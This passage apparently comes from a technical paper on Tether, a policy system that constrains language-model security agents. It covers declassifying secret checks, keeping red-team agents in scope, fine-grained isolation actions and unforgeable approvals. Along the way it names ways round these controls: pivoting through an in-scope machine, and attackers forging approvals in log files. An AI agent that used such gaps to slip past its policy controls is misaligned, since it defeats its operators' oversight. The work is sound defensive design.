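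Secrets need a similar exception. An agent may have to check whether an attacker has replaced a private key. A small program could compare the key with a backup and print only "same" or "different". Because the program had read a Secret file, Tether would still treat the answer as Secret, and the policy would deny it. Declassifying that one word would be reasonable, but letting the agent read the key itself would be much riskier, especially if its language model runs on another company's servers, because the key would then leave the network in the model's input.

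For red-teaming, the owner could drop the rule against reading secrets and keep the one against sending them out. Tether's policy can also deny all connections to hosts that the task doesn't list, which one of the seven invariants covers. This would restrict the agent to its scope, much like the firewall rule for the 254 addresses. But if the agent takes over a machine in scope and uses it to attack another, Tether can check only the traffic to the first machine, so the network would still need its own rules.

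The 11 actions are also too coarse for controlling a defence. Requests to isolate w1 or the domain controller both count as sending data to the isolation server, so a rule can't allow one and deny the other. The proxy already records the address and contents of each request, so a developer could add an action such as `isolate(host)`. Enforcing the limit of two isolated hosts would also require a counter, which Tether doesn't have yet, and all agents would have to share it. Discarding the temporary files wouldn't undo an isolation, so the agent would also need a working way to release a host.

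Finally, the history must include approvals that an attacker can't forge. The incident data used in the SOCpilot experiment had no approval logs, and Kekatos and colleagues found the same gap in the agent benchmarks. They propose that each event record twelve fields, including the time, the object, the source of the data and an approval number. A rule could then allow the agent to restore a server only if the ticket system, in reply to the agent's own query, returned an approval naming that server. An approval found in a log file wouldn't count, because the attacker may have written it.
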